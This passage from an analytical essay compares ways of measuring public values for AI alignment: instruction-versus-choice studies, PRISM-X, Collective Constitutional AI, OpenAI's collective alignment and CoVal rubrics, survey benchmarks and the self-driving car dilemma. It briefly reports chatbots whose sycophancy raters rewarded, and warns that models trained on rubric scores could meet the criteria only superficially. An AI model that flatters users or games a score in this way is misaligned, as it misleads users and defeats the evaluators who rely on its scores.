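Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Their main evidence is that the gap almost closed when an AI wrote the instructions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a description of each person's preferences based on their first 13 choices, and an agent that read only this description was right 73% of the time. The AI's descriptions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for the participants' own.

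That experiment shows a text can contain nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. It doesn't show that participants knew what they wanted and failed to express it, because the AI summarised their behaviour rather than helping them explain themselves. The result also depended on the model. When GPT-5.4 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions, accuracy was 71%, no better than with the participants' own instructions.

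Instructions did worst for people whose choices were hardest to describe. To use invented prizes as an example, someone might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second choice only divides the probabilities in the first by four, so the standard economic theory of risk says the person should choose the same prize both times. Among people who showed no inconsistencies of this kind, the agent given instructions and the agent that saw the person's choices did about equally well. Among those who showed all four inconsistencies the test could detect, the agent that saw the choices did better by about 7 percentage points.

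Participants also chose which agent should act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that turned out to be more accurate, which isn't significantly better than chance. Ellis and Huang conclude that people often don't recognise which method works better for them. They may be right, but the agents disagreed on only about three of each person's 13 questions, so luck could easily decide which one scored higher. Even someone who knew which agent understood them better would often have appeared to choose badly.

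### Why later choices are a biased standard

Ellis and Huang measured success by what people chose later, which gives choice data an advantage. Suppose people's choices match what they would want on reflection 80% of the time, and their mistakes are predictable. An agent that always did what they would want on reflection would score 80%, while an agent that learned to copy their mistakes could score up to 100%.

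This could matter a lot in the lottery study, because six of the 13 questions in each set came from problems designed to reveal inconsistencies. A participant who recognised an inconsistency as a mistake would presumably want the agent to avoid it, but the researchers would have counted that as a wrong prediction. They acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for instance because of impatience or social desirability bias. Inferring what people want from what they choose requires assumptions that often fail for AI users, and those assumptions have to hold for the later choices as well as the earlier ones.

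In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people repeatedly choose which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. When asked what had mattered to them, people ranked urgency first, but urgency had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort of writing the email mattered most to what they chose. Rules based on people's stated rankings predicted 57.7% of the choices, while rules based on their behaviour predicted 61.3%.

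Lai and colleagues overstate this when they call it a "complete preference inversion". People ranked effort almost as high as urgency, with average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06 out of 4. The near-zero correlation for urgency comes from only 16 email scenarios, so its 95% range runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, although another analysis of the same choices found no significant effect either. The behavioural rules also had an advantage because they were derived from the same people's choices. And because the study used those choices as its standard, it couldn't count help with an urgent email as a success if the person hadn't chosen it, even if they would have been grateful for it.

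Written statements can look much more reliable if the standard is how well they predict what people will endorse later. In 2025, Kirk and colleagues showed PRISM-X participants their own 2023 instructions for an AI, and 92% agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. Judging statements by later agreement has its own bias, because people tend to agree with statements, especially their own. When given the chance, 47% of participants edited their instructions.

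Lotteries are also an unusually favourable case for learning from choices, because the new questions closely resembled the old ones and only the participant's own money was at stake. An agent can't learn from choices between lotteries whether to contradict a frightened patient. With an instruction such as "never hide a serious risk", a person can cover situations they have never faced and express a view about how an AI should treat other people. Nobody has shown that two choices would be as good as an instruction for moral questions, which the same person may answer differently from one day to the next.

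### Four reasons for a gap

Someone might write that an AI should always correct a user's medical mistakes, then prefer a reply that leaves one uncorrected. They may have meant only dangerous mistakes and worded the instruction badly. The question may have been so abstract that they agreed with the principle without imagining a worried user. They may have changed their mind since. Or they may still believe in the principle but have given in to the pleasure of being told they were right.

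A developer would respond differently in each case. Someone who worded an instruction badly needs help rewriting it, while someone who answered an abstract question needs a more specific one. If people change their minds, the developer should ask again. If their ideals conflict with their impulses, better questions won't remove the conflict, and someone has to decide which to follow.

Poor wording may explain part of the gap in the lottery experiment, though the AI-written descriptions don't prove it. Abstract questions are a likely cause of the gap in PRISM, where how much people rewarded length was related to their specific requests about length but not detectably to their priorities. They may also be a cause in the email study, because a general ranking of urgency leaves out the kind of email. People wanted help more with urgent routine emails than with urgent unfamiliar ones, though the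 interaction wasn't statistically significant.

Changes of mind probably explain little in these studies. The lottery experiment took 27 minutes on average, and the original PRISM tasks about 70. Most PRISM-X participants stood by what they had written two years earlier, even though the share using AI daily had risen from 5% to 32%. The main change was that the share wanting personalised guidance rose from 42% to 50%. Moral choices may change faster. Keswani and colleagues built a statistical model of each person's kidney decisions in each session, and models from sessions further apart agreed less. But the correlation between agreement and time was only −0.12, so time accounted for about 1% of the variation.

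The best evidence of a conflict between ideals and impulses is that people reward flattery. In PRISM-X, an AI grader scored the chatbots' sycophancy from 1 to 10. Each extra point was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher on the 100-point scale, even after adjusting for length and other traits. Few people would ask for a flattering chatbot, so participants seem to have acted on impulse, though they may have made a mistake because they didn't notice the flattery. The researchers didn't ask whether participants would still want those replies once someone pointed out the flattery.

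### A study that could tell them apart

Any study of the gap between what people say they want and what they choose first has to allow for noise. In PRISM-X, people both rated and ranked the four chatbots after talking to them, and the two measures agreed on a person's favourite only 68.8% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when the same person in PRISM rated two nearly identical exchanges, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. If a person picks their preferred reply 87% of the time, even a perfect description of their preferences will match only 87% of their choices.

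Researchers can estimate the noise by repeating some choices within a session as well as between sessions, as Keswani and colleagues did. Someone who gives two different answers within about 20 minutes probably hasn't changed their mind, so only the extra inconsistency between sessions is evidence of change.

For the medical question, researchers could write pairs of replies that contain the same information and differ only in whether they openly correct the user. Participants would first state what they want from an AI and then choose between the replies. Random changes to the procedure could separate the four causes:

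| Possible cause | Change to the procedure | Result if the cause is real |
|---|---|---|
| Poor wording | Help a random half rewrite their instruction before they choose | Their choices match the instruction better |
| Abstract question | Ask a random half about specific situations instead of AI in general | Their choices match their answers better |
| Changed mind | Repeat the instruction and some of the choices a month later | Both change in the same direction, by more than the noise |
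| Ideal against impulse | Have a random half choose a setting for next week instead of a reply now | The setting matches the instruction better than the immediate choices do |

People need to get the help with rewriting before they make their choices. Otherwise the helper could just describe what they chose, as the AI did in the lottery study. Researchers should also assign the help and the specific questions independently, so that people get one, the other, both or neither. A specific question may itself make people write more clearly, so without all four groups it would be hard to tell which change had closed the gap.

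A sample of 800 people could be enough for this study. If 30% of choices contradict the instruction and each person makes one choice, the difference between the two halves of the sample has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, which gives researchers a good chance of detecting a 9-point improvement. Several choices per person would make the estimate more precise. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people state both abstract and concrete preferences about the same traits before rating answers that vary in those traits.

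Even this design would mostly judge statements by how well they match choices. To avoid relying on that standard alone, researchers could show people both replies again whenever their instruction and choice conflicted, and ask which one the assistant should give in future. If someone still wants the correction they passed over, their earlier choice was probably an impulse or a slip. If they prefer the gentler reply even after thinking about it, the instruction was probably wrong or incomplete. The researchers shouldn't remind people which reply they picked, because people can give reasons even for choices they never made, as Chen and colleagues note.

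## How do alignment projects collect and combine public values?

A developer who knew exactly what every user wanted would still have to decide what to do when users want different things. Suppose 100 people rate two replies to a patient who has misdiagnosed a rash. Response A plays down the mistake and response B corrects it. Everyone rates B at 60 out of 100, while sixty people rate A at 70 and the other forty rate it at 10. Most people prefer A, but B has the higher average rating, since A's average is only 46 (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10).

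Other reasonable rules also disagree about which response is better:

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 60 | 40 | A |
| Average rating | 46 | 60 | B |
| Lowest rating | 10 | 60 | B |
| People who rate it 50 or more | 60 | 100 | B |
| People who rate it 65 or more | 60 | 0 | A |
| Average after rescaling each person's ratings | 0.2 | −0.2 | A |

Researchers often rescale ratings to each person's own average and spread, because some people use the ends of a scale more freely than others. If each person rates only two options, and rates them differently, the rescaled ratings are always +1 and −1, so averaging them amounts to a majority vote. This is fair if people who gave an option a very low rating just use low numbers readily, but not if they find that option intolerable, and researchers can't tell which is true from the ratings alone.

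Averaging also rewards people who exaggerate their ratings. If the sixty gave B 0 instead of 60, B's average would fall to 24 and A would win. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) warn that majority rule can let most people override a minority, while adding up ratings can give fanatics too much influence.

Training on human feedback often uses people's choices between responses, so it would favour A here. A standard method of turning choices into scores would put A ahead by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, whether the forty people who chose the other response mildly dislike A or hate it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes such training as aligning models with people's average preferences, but in this example the average rating favours the other response.

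### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI to serve people with different values. Sorensen and colleagues propose three forms of it.

A model can present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, an approach called Overton pluralism after the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable. It suits questions on which a user may benefit from seeing several views, such as whether to tell a dying relative the full prognosis. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a small model to present this range by itself, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several models.

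Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, an answer can qualify because there is suggestive evidence for it or because "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The belief that antibiotics help with a cold could therefore qualify just because many people hold it. They warn about false balance and allow developers to add restrictions. For medical facts, a developer would have to rule that popularity isn't enough.

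A model can also adopt a particular perspective when asked, which they call steerable pluralism. In the rash example, giving A to the sixty and B to the forty would produce an average rating of 66, higher than giving everyone the same response. But if the model has to infer which group a user belongs to, it must be right more than 77% of the time to do better than giving everyone B. (With accuracy p, the average is 40 + 26p.) Letting users choose a setting avoids the guesswork but still leaves the sixty with a mistaken idea about their rash, so someone must decide which answers users can change.

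The third form, distributional pluralism, means a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. This is useful for simulating a survey but often bad for giving advice. If 70% of people favour one answer and 30% another, a model that always gives the majority's answer will match a random user 70% of the time, while one that copies the split will match only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). The model that copies the split will also repeat a harmful opinion as often as the public holds it.

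Some decisions can't preserve every view, because people who disagree have to end up with one text. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) gives the examples of a shared safety policy and a model's constitution, the written principles developers use to train it.

### Writing a constitution by vote

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried to let the public write such a text. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population on age, gender, income and region. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter may have excluded many people, since only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023.

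Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants could agree, disagree or pass on each statement, and had to vote on at least 30 before adding their own. Altogether they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model, in 2023, had no means of reporting anything. That technical limit kept a question about values out of the constitution, although an AI agent with access to email can report illegal activity.

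The researchers chose among the remaining statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the share of each group that agreed and multiplied the two shares. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants and 95% of its members agree with a statement, but only 30% of the smaller group do. Overall, 88.5% of participants agree, but the group-aware score is only 0.285 (0.95 × 0.30), so the statement fails.

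The cut-off was 0.723, which corresponds to about 85% agreement in both groups. Huang and colleagues chose it so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, to reduce the risk of the training going wrong. The exact cut-off mattered because the median statement scored 0.70, just below it. If all the votes were for the 275 surviving statements, each received an average of about 139. With two equal groups, a score near the cut-off would then have a standard error of about 0.05, so a different sample of voters could have moved many statements across the cut-off.

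Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, then reworded them for use in Constitutional AI. In this training method, a model compares possible responses using written principles, and its judgments replace some of the human ratings. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but this wording turns a minimum standard into something to maximise. If two replies to a mistaken patient are both respectful enough, the principle still favours the more deferential one.

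"Collective Constitutional AI" trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, so differences between the models should come from the principles. The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public constitution emphasised impartiality and access for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did, and it more often described good behaviour than forbade bad behaviour.

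The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. The model trained on public input showed less bias on all nine social dimensions in a standard test. Anthropic's model was slightly more harmless, with a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, but the difference was only just statistically significant. It had been reasonable to worry that public input would damage the model, but it didn't noticeably do so.

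The conversations suggest that the constitutions may have affected how the models correct users. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. But these are selected examples, and Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

### How much did people agree?

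Huang and colleagues also measured how divided the votes on each statement were. The score was 1 minus the gap between the share of votes agreeing and the share disagreeing, so a statement with 80% agreement and 5% disagreement would score 0.25. The median score across statements was also 0.25, and they concluded that participants tended to agree about how chatbots should behave.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what people wrote in PRISM and concluded nearly the opposite, that developers who pursue a single aligned model rely on an "illusion of consensus". The two results are compatible because people can vote overwhelmingly for an honest AI and still mean different things by honesty, as the PRISM answers showed. Votes on short statements, like rating scales, also never force participants to choose between two good things. The low division is good evidence that Americans share broad ideals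 for AI, but much weaker evidence that they would agree about a particular reply.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule, since the chosen principles apply even to users who disagree with them. The group-aware measure reduces this problem only when the disagreement is between voting groups. It gave no extra protection to people in either group who objected to a principle that most of their group supported.

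The public also had no power to make Anthropic use the result. According to *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025), the company adopted only one of the publicly chosen principles in its later models, although it acknowledged how little the two constitutions overlapped. The experiment did show that a developer can train a working model on public principles.

### Comparing people's choices with a company's rules

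OpenAI compared its existing Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries (*Collective alignment*, 2025). Around a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four responses to each request, explained their choices and rated written criteria for a good response. They didn't read the Spec. The requests were invented, and the choices had no consequences for the participants.

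The company then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. That last topic is close to the question of whether an assistant should correct a mistaken patient, so the overall figure is weak evidence that the Spec matches public views on that question.

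The 80% also depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training had involved human preferences. Where the Spec was vague, the model might have ranked responses highly because people tend to like them. This would make the Spec look closer to public opinion than it is.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as how people would want a chatbot to handle an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but one researcher can't read responses from a million people.

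The proposals then went to internal review, where staff considered safety, practical constraints and other planned changes. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary by a software vendor, gives details of three decisions:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic or politician, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
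| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI already intended to allow it but wanted more work on safeguards |

OpenAI adopted the change that required the least of it. Still, refusing tailored political content is defensible, because a participant who ranks one persuasive message isn't judging what happens when a campaign sends a different version to every voter. OpenAI acknowledges that people judged each case alone, for example considering erotica without weighing children's safety. But a company could use the same argument to dismiss any result it dislikes, so it matters that OpenAI published its reasons.

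The company also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. This would have been easy to do, since many of them returned for a later study.

Public input remains advisory. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can suggest changes to the Spec and that staff from several departments approve them. The Spec leaves some disagreements to users within limits that the company sets, which is an example of steerable pluralism. Users can change a model's tone by how they write, but they must ask explicitly to override its defaults on truthfulness and objectivity, and they can't override its main safety rules.

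### CoVal: asking for reasons as well as rankings

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues), which used the same participants' answers in more detail to study why people preferred one response to another. After ranking four responses to a request, each participant had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (a response should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

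After removing unclear and irrelevant material, the researchers had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. One request was about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. People wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides, and they didn't want the response to imply that poorer people are lazy.

The full version of the dataset, CoVal-full, keeps criteria that conflict. To score a response, the researchers take each criterion it meets and multiply the average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up the results and divide by the highest achievable total. Here is an invented example for a patient who wants antibiotics for a cold:

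| Criterion | Average rating | Raters | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that antibiotics don't treat colds | 5 | 16 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Opens with reassurance | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Lectures the patient | −4 | 16 | −4 × 2 = −8 |

The highest possible total is 20, for a response that explains and reassures without lecturing. A response that only explains scores 10/20 = 0.5, and one that explains and lectures scores (10 − 8)/20 = 0.1.

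In this example, one person's passionate demand for reassurance counts as much as 16 people's moderate support for the explanation. Multiplying by the number of raters instead of its fourth root would make the explanation count eight times as much as the reassurance. The fourth root gives unusual concerns more weight, but people probably give high ratings to criteria they wrote themselves. With about 15 criteria per request and only six ready-made ones, these could make up a large part of the score. Hitzig and colleagues accept that there is no single correct way to combine the ratings.

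The shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria that are meant to be compatible, and a response's score is the share of them it meets. This makes the scores easier to interpret but hides disagreement. For example, on a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some people wanted the response to include relevant Islamic context and others wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but the four core criteria for this request don't mention religion.

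Some criteria still conflicted after the pruning. One parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the core criteria, the model should avoid expressing personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. The faster of two GPT-5 models got credit for meeting both criteria. But its published reply left a blank for the family's belief and never affirmed that same-sex relationships are equally legitimate, so at least some of the scoring was too generous.

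### How well do the scores predict new rankings?

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores by having 982 people rank three responses to each of 140 of the requests. The responses were the previous favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the criteria, and a version rewritten only to be clearer and more helpful. 685 of the people had taken part before and 297 were new.

When two responses had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score slightly more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The result was similar for new participants, which suggests that the criteria didn't just reflect the tastes of those who wrote them. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering 75% of pairs correctly with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core.

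These figures are consistent if people were quite divided. Suppose 70% of people prefer the more popular response in every pair. A score that picks the more popular response 75% of the time will match an individual's choice 60% of the time (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). Even a score that always picked it would match only 70% of individual choices. Most of the first score's error would therefore come from disagreement between people, which no single score can remove.

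The test also favoured the scores, because the researchers had written one of the three responses to satisfy the criteria. Adding material to meet the criteria could have made that response longer, and people who rated answers in PRISM tended to prefer longer ones. The generally improved version is a partial control, since it went through the same number of rewrites.

On the original four responses, which nobody had written to fit the criteria, CoVal-full matched the crowd's order for 61% of pairs and CoVal-core for 58%. GPT-5 Thinking had agreed with the same participants about 80% of the time when it applied the Spec. The two projects may have counted agreement differently. The model may also have drawn on what it had learned about people's tastes, which is a more likely explanation than a company's rules predicting people's rankings better than their own criteria do.

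CoVal's main advantage is that anyone can inspect the reasons behind a score. A critic who objects to a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes, which isn't possible with votes alone. Hitzig and colleagues warn against training models just to raise the score, since a model could learn to write long replies that meet the criteria only superficially.

### Surveys as yardsticks for models

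Other researchers check whose opinions a model's answers resemble by giving it questions from existing surveys and comparing its answers with those of a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used collections of questions: OpinionQA, based on American polls, and GlobalOpinionQA, which covers many countries. Work from 2023, described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), found that models' default answers were closest to public opinion in the US and some European and South American countries.

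Training models to be helpful and harmless may make them less representative of the public. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after such training, using a distance that is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The distance between Google's Gemma and the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52, compared with 0.26 between the Japanese and American publics. Those models are old, but a newer one still gave a narrower range of answers than people do. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), people chose the extreme options on survey questions 27% of the time, while GPT-5.4-mini chose them 2.4% of the time.

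A closer match between a model's opinions and the public's may not be an improvement, because a model can become less representative by doing what the public wants. When Huang and colleagues tested their two models on OpinionQA, the one trained on the public's principles was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group. They think this is because that model more often declined to give political opinions, in keeping with the public's demand for impartiality.

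These comparisons also depend heavily on procedure. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models. The distance in this table is the average squared difference between the answers of one model, Mistral, and the average American answers, with all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| Instructions to the model | Always takes the likeliest next word | Varies its wording at random |
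|---|---|---|
| Give only a number | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Explain, then give a number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Western countries differ from one another by 0.009 to 0.024 on this measure, and Germany and Iran differ by 0.069. Depending on the procedure, the same model seemed either as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or much further from Americans than Iranians are from Germans.

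Even the closest match was partly superficial. People's opinions tend to be related, so someone with one religious view is likely to hold certain others. Libovický measured how much these relationships differed between populations and got values of 0.64 to 0.95 for pairs of countries, but 1.62 for Mistral and the US in the setting where their average answers were closest. A developer who used Mistral to predict how a group of Americans would answer a new question could get badly inaccurate results.

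The format of the answer options also affects the results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that reversing the order of the options, or asking for a letter instead of the full answer, often shifted a model's average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. The paper also re-examined a report that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose neutrality in every comparison when that option was available.

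Khan and colleagues rightly conclude that forcing a model to choose can create an apparent bias. But the model's neutral answers don't prove that it would treat people equally, because it may just have learned to pick the safe option when there is one. Some decisions have no neutral option, such as which patient gets the only available hospital bed.

Open-ended questions can reveal problems that rating scales miss. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compared 11 models with human judgments about restricting rights. No model differed significantly from people on a rating scale, but nine did in written answers, and most of those endorsed restrictions more than people did. People mostly use chatbots by writing to them, so the written answers are probably the better guide to how a model will behave.

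*GYROval* (2026) notes that one team found models fairly consistent across multiple-choice and open questions, and that researchers disagree about which direction forced choices shift the results. A conclusion that holds in only one format is suspect, so it makes sense to test several.

### Why none of these projects times people's responses

None of the projects described here used an IAT or any other timed measure of people's associations. Khan and colleagues call one of their tests "implicit", but it tests models. They asked models to judge job applications written to reflect different cultural values, without asking about those values directly.

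One likely reason is that timed tasks don't produce anything a developer could put in a constitution or use to score a response. They are also slow. An IAT takes about six minutes, so testing all 275 Polis statements would take each participant more than 27 hours, even if the statements could be turned into categories.

Implicit tests also have less authority than votes. Developers have some obligation to follow a principle in the public constitution because people read it and voted for it. If a timed test showed that the same people associated AI with obedience, few of them would accept that as a reason to build an obedient chatbot, and they would have no way to dispute the score.

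## When the measures disagree, which should guide an AI?

A measure can predict what people will do without giving anyone a reason to act on the prediction. Suppose a usage log predicts almost perfectly when a man who is trying to stop gambling will open a betting app. A betting company could use the forecast to send him an offer, and an AI assistant could use it to help him block the app. The forecast is equally accurate either way, so someone has to ask him which use he would want.

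The measure that predicts choices more accurately therefore isn't always the better guide for an AI. In the lottery experiment, the agent that saw people's choices predicted new ones slightly better than the agent that read their instructions. That is a good reason to use choices to predict which lottery someone will pick or whether they would like a shorter answer, but not to decide whether an assistant should correct a patient's dangerous mistake.

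### The case for what people say

The argument for giving stated views more authority has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI should follow standards that people would defend.
2. What people say on reflection is what they would defend.
3. So when they conflict, people's statements outrank their associations and impulses.

The premise about defensible standards is attractive because AI affects people who never chose it. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should be able to justify an AI's goals to everyone with a stake in them, on grounds that nobody can reasonably reject. Wanting something is not such a ground if it harms someone else. But people don't have to justify mere tastes, such as liking blunt answers, and an assistant can follow those without a justification.

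People can also sincerely defend bad standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of raters who mostly fail to notice antisemitic tropes, and whose ratings would then teach a model to be harmful. *Position* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that even coherent preferences often drive societies towards dysfunction, so AI should follow people's aspirations instead. But a developer who decides what those aspirations are without asking people will substitute its own. A better response is to require that people could defend a standard to those it might hurt, not only to others who share their blind spots.

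A bigger problem with the premise about reflection is that most survey answers involve very little of it. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that Meta and Stanford University ran in October 2023 on how chatbots should behave. Beforehand, only 25% of the Brazilian participants and 40% of the German ones could say what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate", or make things up. People who don't know that chatbots invent facts can still answer questions about which sources chatbots should use, but they don't know why the choice matters.

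Statements can also be conformist. That isn't always a fault, since people learn most of their values from others and may defend a view they picked up from their parents against anybody. Conformity is more worrying when people would drop a view if it were safe to do so, or if they had known anything else. Li cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. For example, a patient whose doctors have never explained anything may say that explanations don't matter.

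Asking for reasons helps with both problems. Li describes "thin" values, which come with little justification, and "thick" ones, which include reasons why they should be norms. "Always correct me" is thin. A developer given the thicker "Correct me if I could get hurt, because I can't check medical facts myself" knows when the rule applies and what would count against it.

The argument therefore works for statements that people have weighed against the likely downsides and can give reasons for. A survey answer given in ten seconds may involve no more reflection than a thumbs-up.

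### What choices and automatic reactions can add

Choices also deserve some weight because they show what people will give up to get something else. Someone who rates both privacy and convenience highly in a survey still has to decide between them when an app offers a useful feature in return for their data. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score learned from people's preferences can be adequate for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade quality against cost.

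People face different costs, though. A tenant who takes a chatbot's legal advice instead of a solicitor's may do so only because solicitors are expensive, so the choice doesn't show that tenants want less reliable advice.

Choices can also contradict one another. If someone picks A over B, B over C and C over A, no ranking of the three fits. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that an AI that copied such choices would imitate the person's lack of oversight instead of supporting their interests. It proposes building in rules of consistency that nearly everyone accepts. Under those rules, at least one of the three choices has to go, but the rules don't determine which, so the AI would still need to ask the person.

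The case for relying on automatic reactions is that people may feel discomfort they can't put into words. For example, care-home residents might say they are happy for a robot to help them wash, but tense up whenever it approaches. They may have noticed, without being able to say so, that it moves too fast or comes from behind, and staff who relied only on what residents said would miss this.

The staff could reasonably slow the robot down immediately, before anyone knows why the residents tense up. Fear is unpleasant whether or not a person endorses it, and this is easy to do and to reverse. The residents' distress, which they would surely agree is bad, is enough to justify the change, so the staff don't have to assume that tense muscles express the residents' true opinion of robots.

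Now suppose the residents tense up more when a Black nurse appears on the robot's screen. Their physical reaction might be identical, but the home shouldn't replace the nurse, because nobody could defend that decision to the nurse. An automatic reaction can't justify a change by itself, since either a hazard or a prejudice could cause it.

So when people have an association they don't endorse, that justifies asking them more about it and taking harmless precautions in the meantime. It might also justify a change that counteracts the association. A manager who learns that she reacts faster to some applicants' names than to others, and thinks this is unfair, has a good reason to want an AI to hide the names. Here too, the AI would be acting on the view she would defend. An IAT score is a weaker basis for these steps than visible tension, since it partly reflects familiarity and skill at sorting.

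After discussion, most participants in the Meta experiment supported letting chatbots use a person's emotional cues to guide a conversation, but only if the person knows about it. Support ranged from 61% in the United States to 76% in Germany. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants in a later forum in five other countries also wanted an AI to tell them when it was picking up on emotional cues. A developer who secretly adjusted a chatbot to users' unspoken reactions would be ignoring what people say about that practice.

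### The citizen and the buyer

Sometimes the same people say two things that conflict. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about a self-driving car that must either hit pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. In one survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian.

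Another 259 people considered versions in which they were in the car, in some cases with a family member. Even with a relative aboard, they rated the sacrifice as moral on average (between 54 and 66 out of 100, allowing for sampling error). But the median likelihood they gave of buying a car that would sacrifice them was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers.

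Both answers are stated preferences, since nobody bought a car, so they don't show a gap between words and deeds. The difference is that people were thinking as citizens when they gave one and as buyers when they gave the other. This is clearer in a further survey, which asked people to divide 100 points between several ways of programming a car. They gave the self-sacrificing version a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a program for other people's cars, but 33 as one they would buy.

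The buyer's answer is a poor candidate for a public value in Bozeman's sense, which concerns what everybody is owed. The buyer wants their own car to protect them while other cars protect pedestrians. If people didn't know which of the eleven people in the scenario they would be, they would have a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car sacrificed its passenger and a 10 in 11 chance if it protected the passenger. Buyers prefer the protective car because they know they will be the passenger.

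People's answers as citizens were themselves divided, so the 76% approval doesn't establish that the government should impose such sacrifices. When Bonnefon and colleagues asked 376 people whether the law should enforce them, average agreement stayed below the midpoint, even when the sacrifice would save ten lives. These answers may be consistent, since many people admire those who donate a kidney to a stranger but would be horrified by a law that required it.

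The buyer's answer also matters as a prediction of sales. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents. Suppose, for illustration, that the two ratings were the shares of traffic that became self-driving, and that deaths fell in proportion. Out of every 1,000 deaths with human drivers, 469 would remain without the regulation (1,000 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.59)) and 811 with it. The regulation would have to save 342 lives in rare dilemmas to make up the difference.

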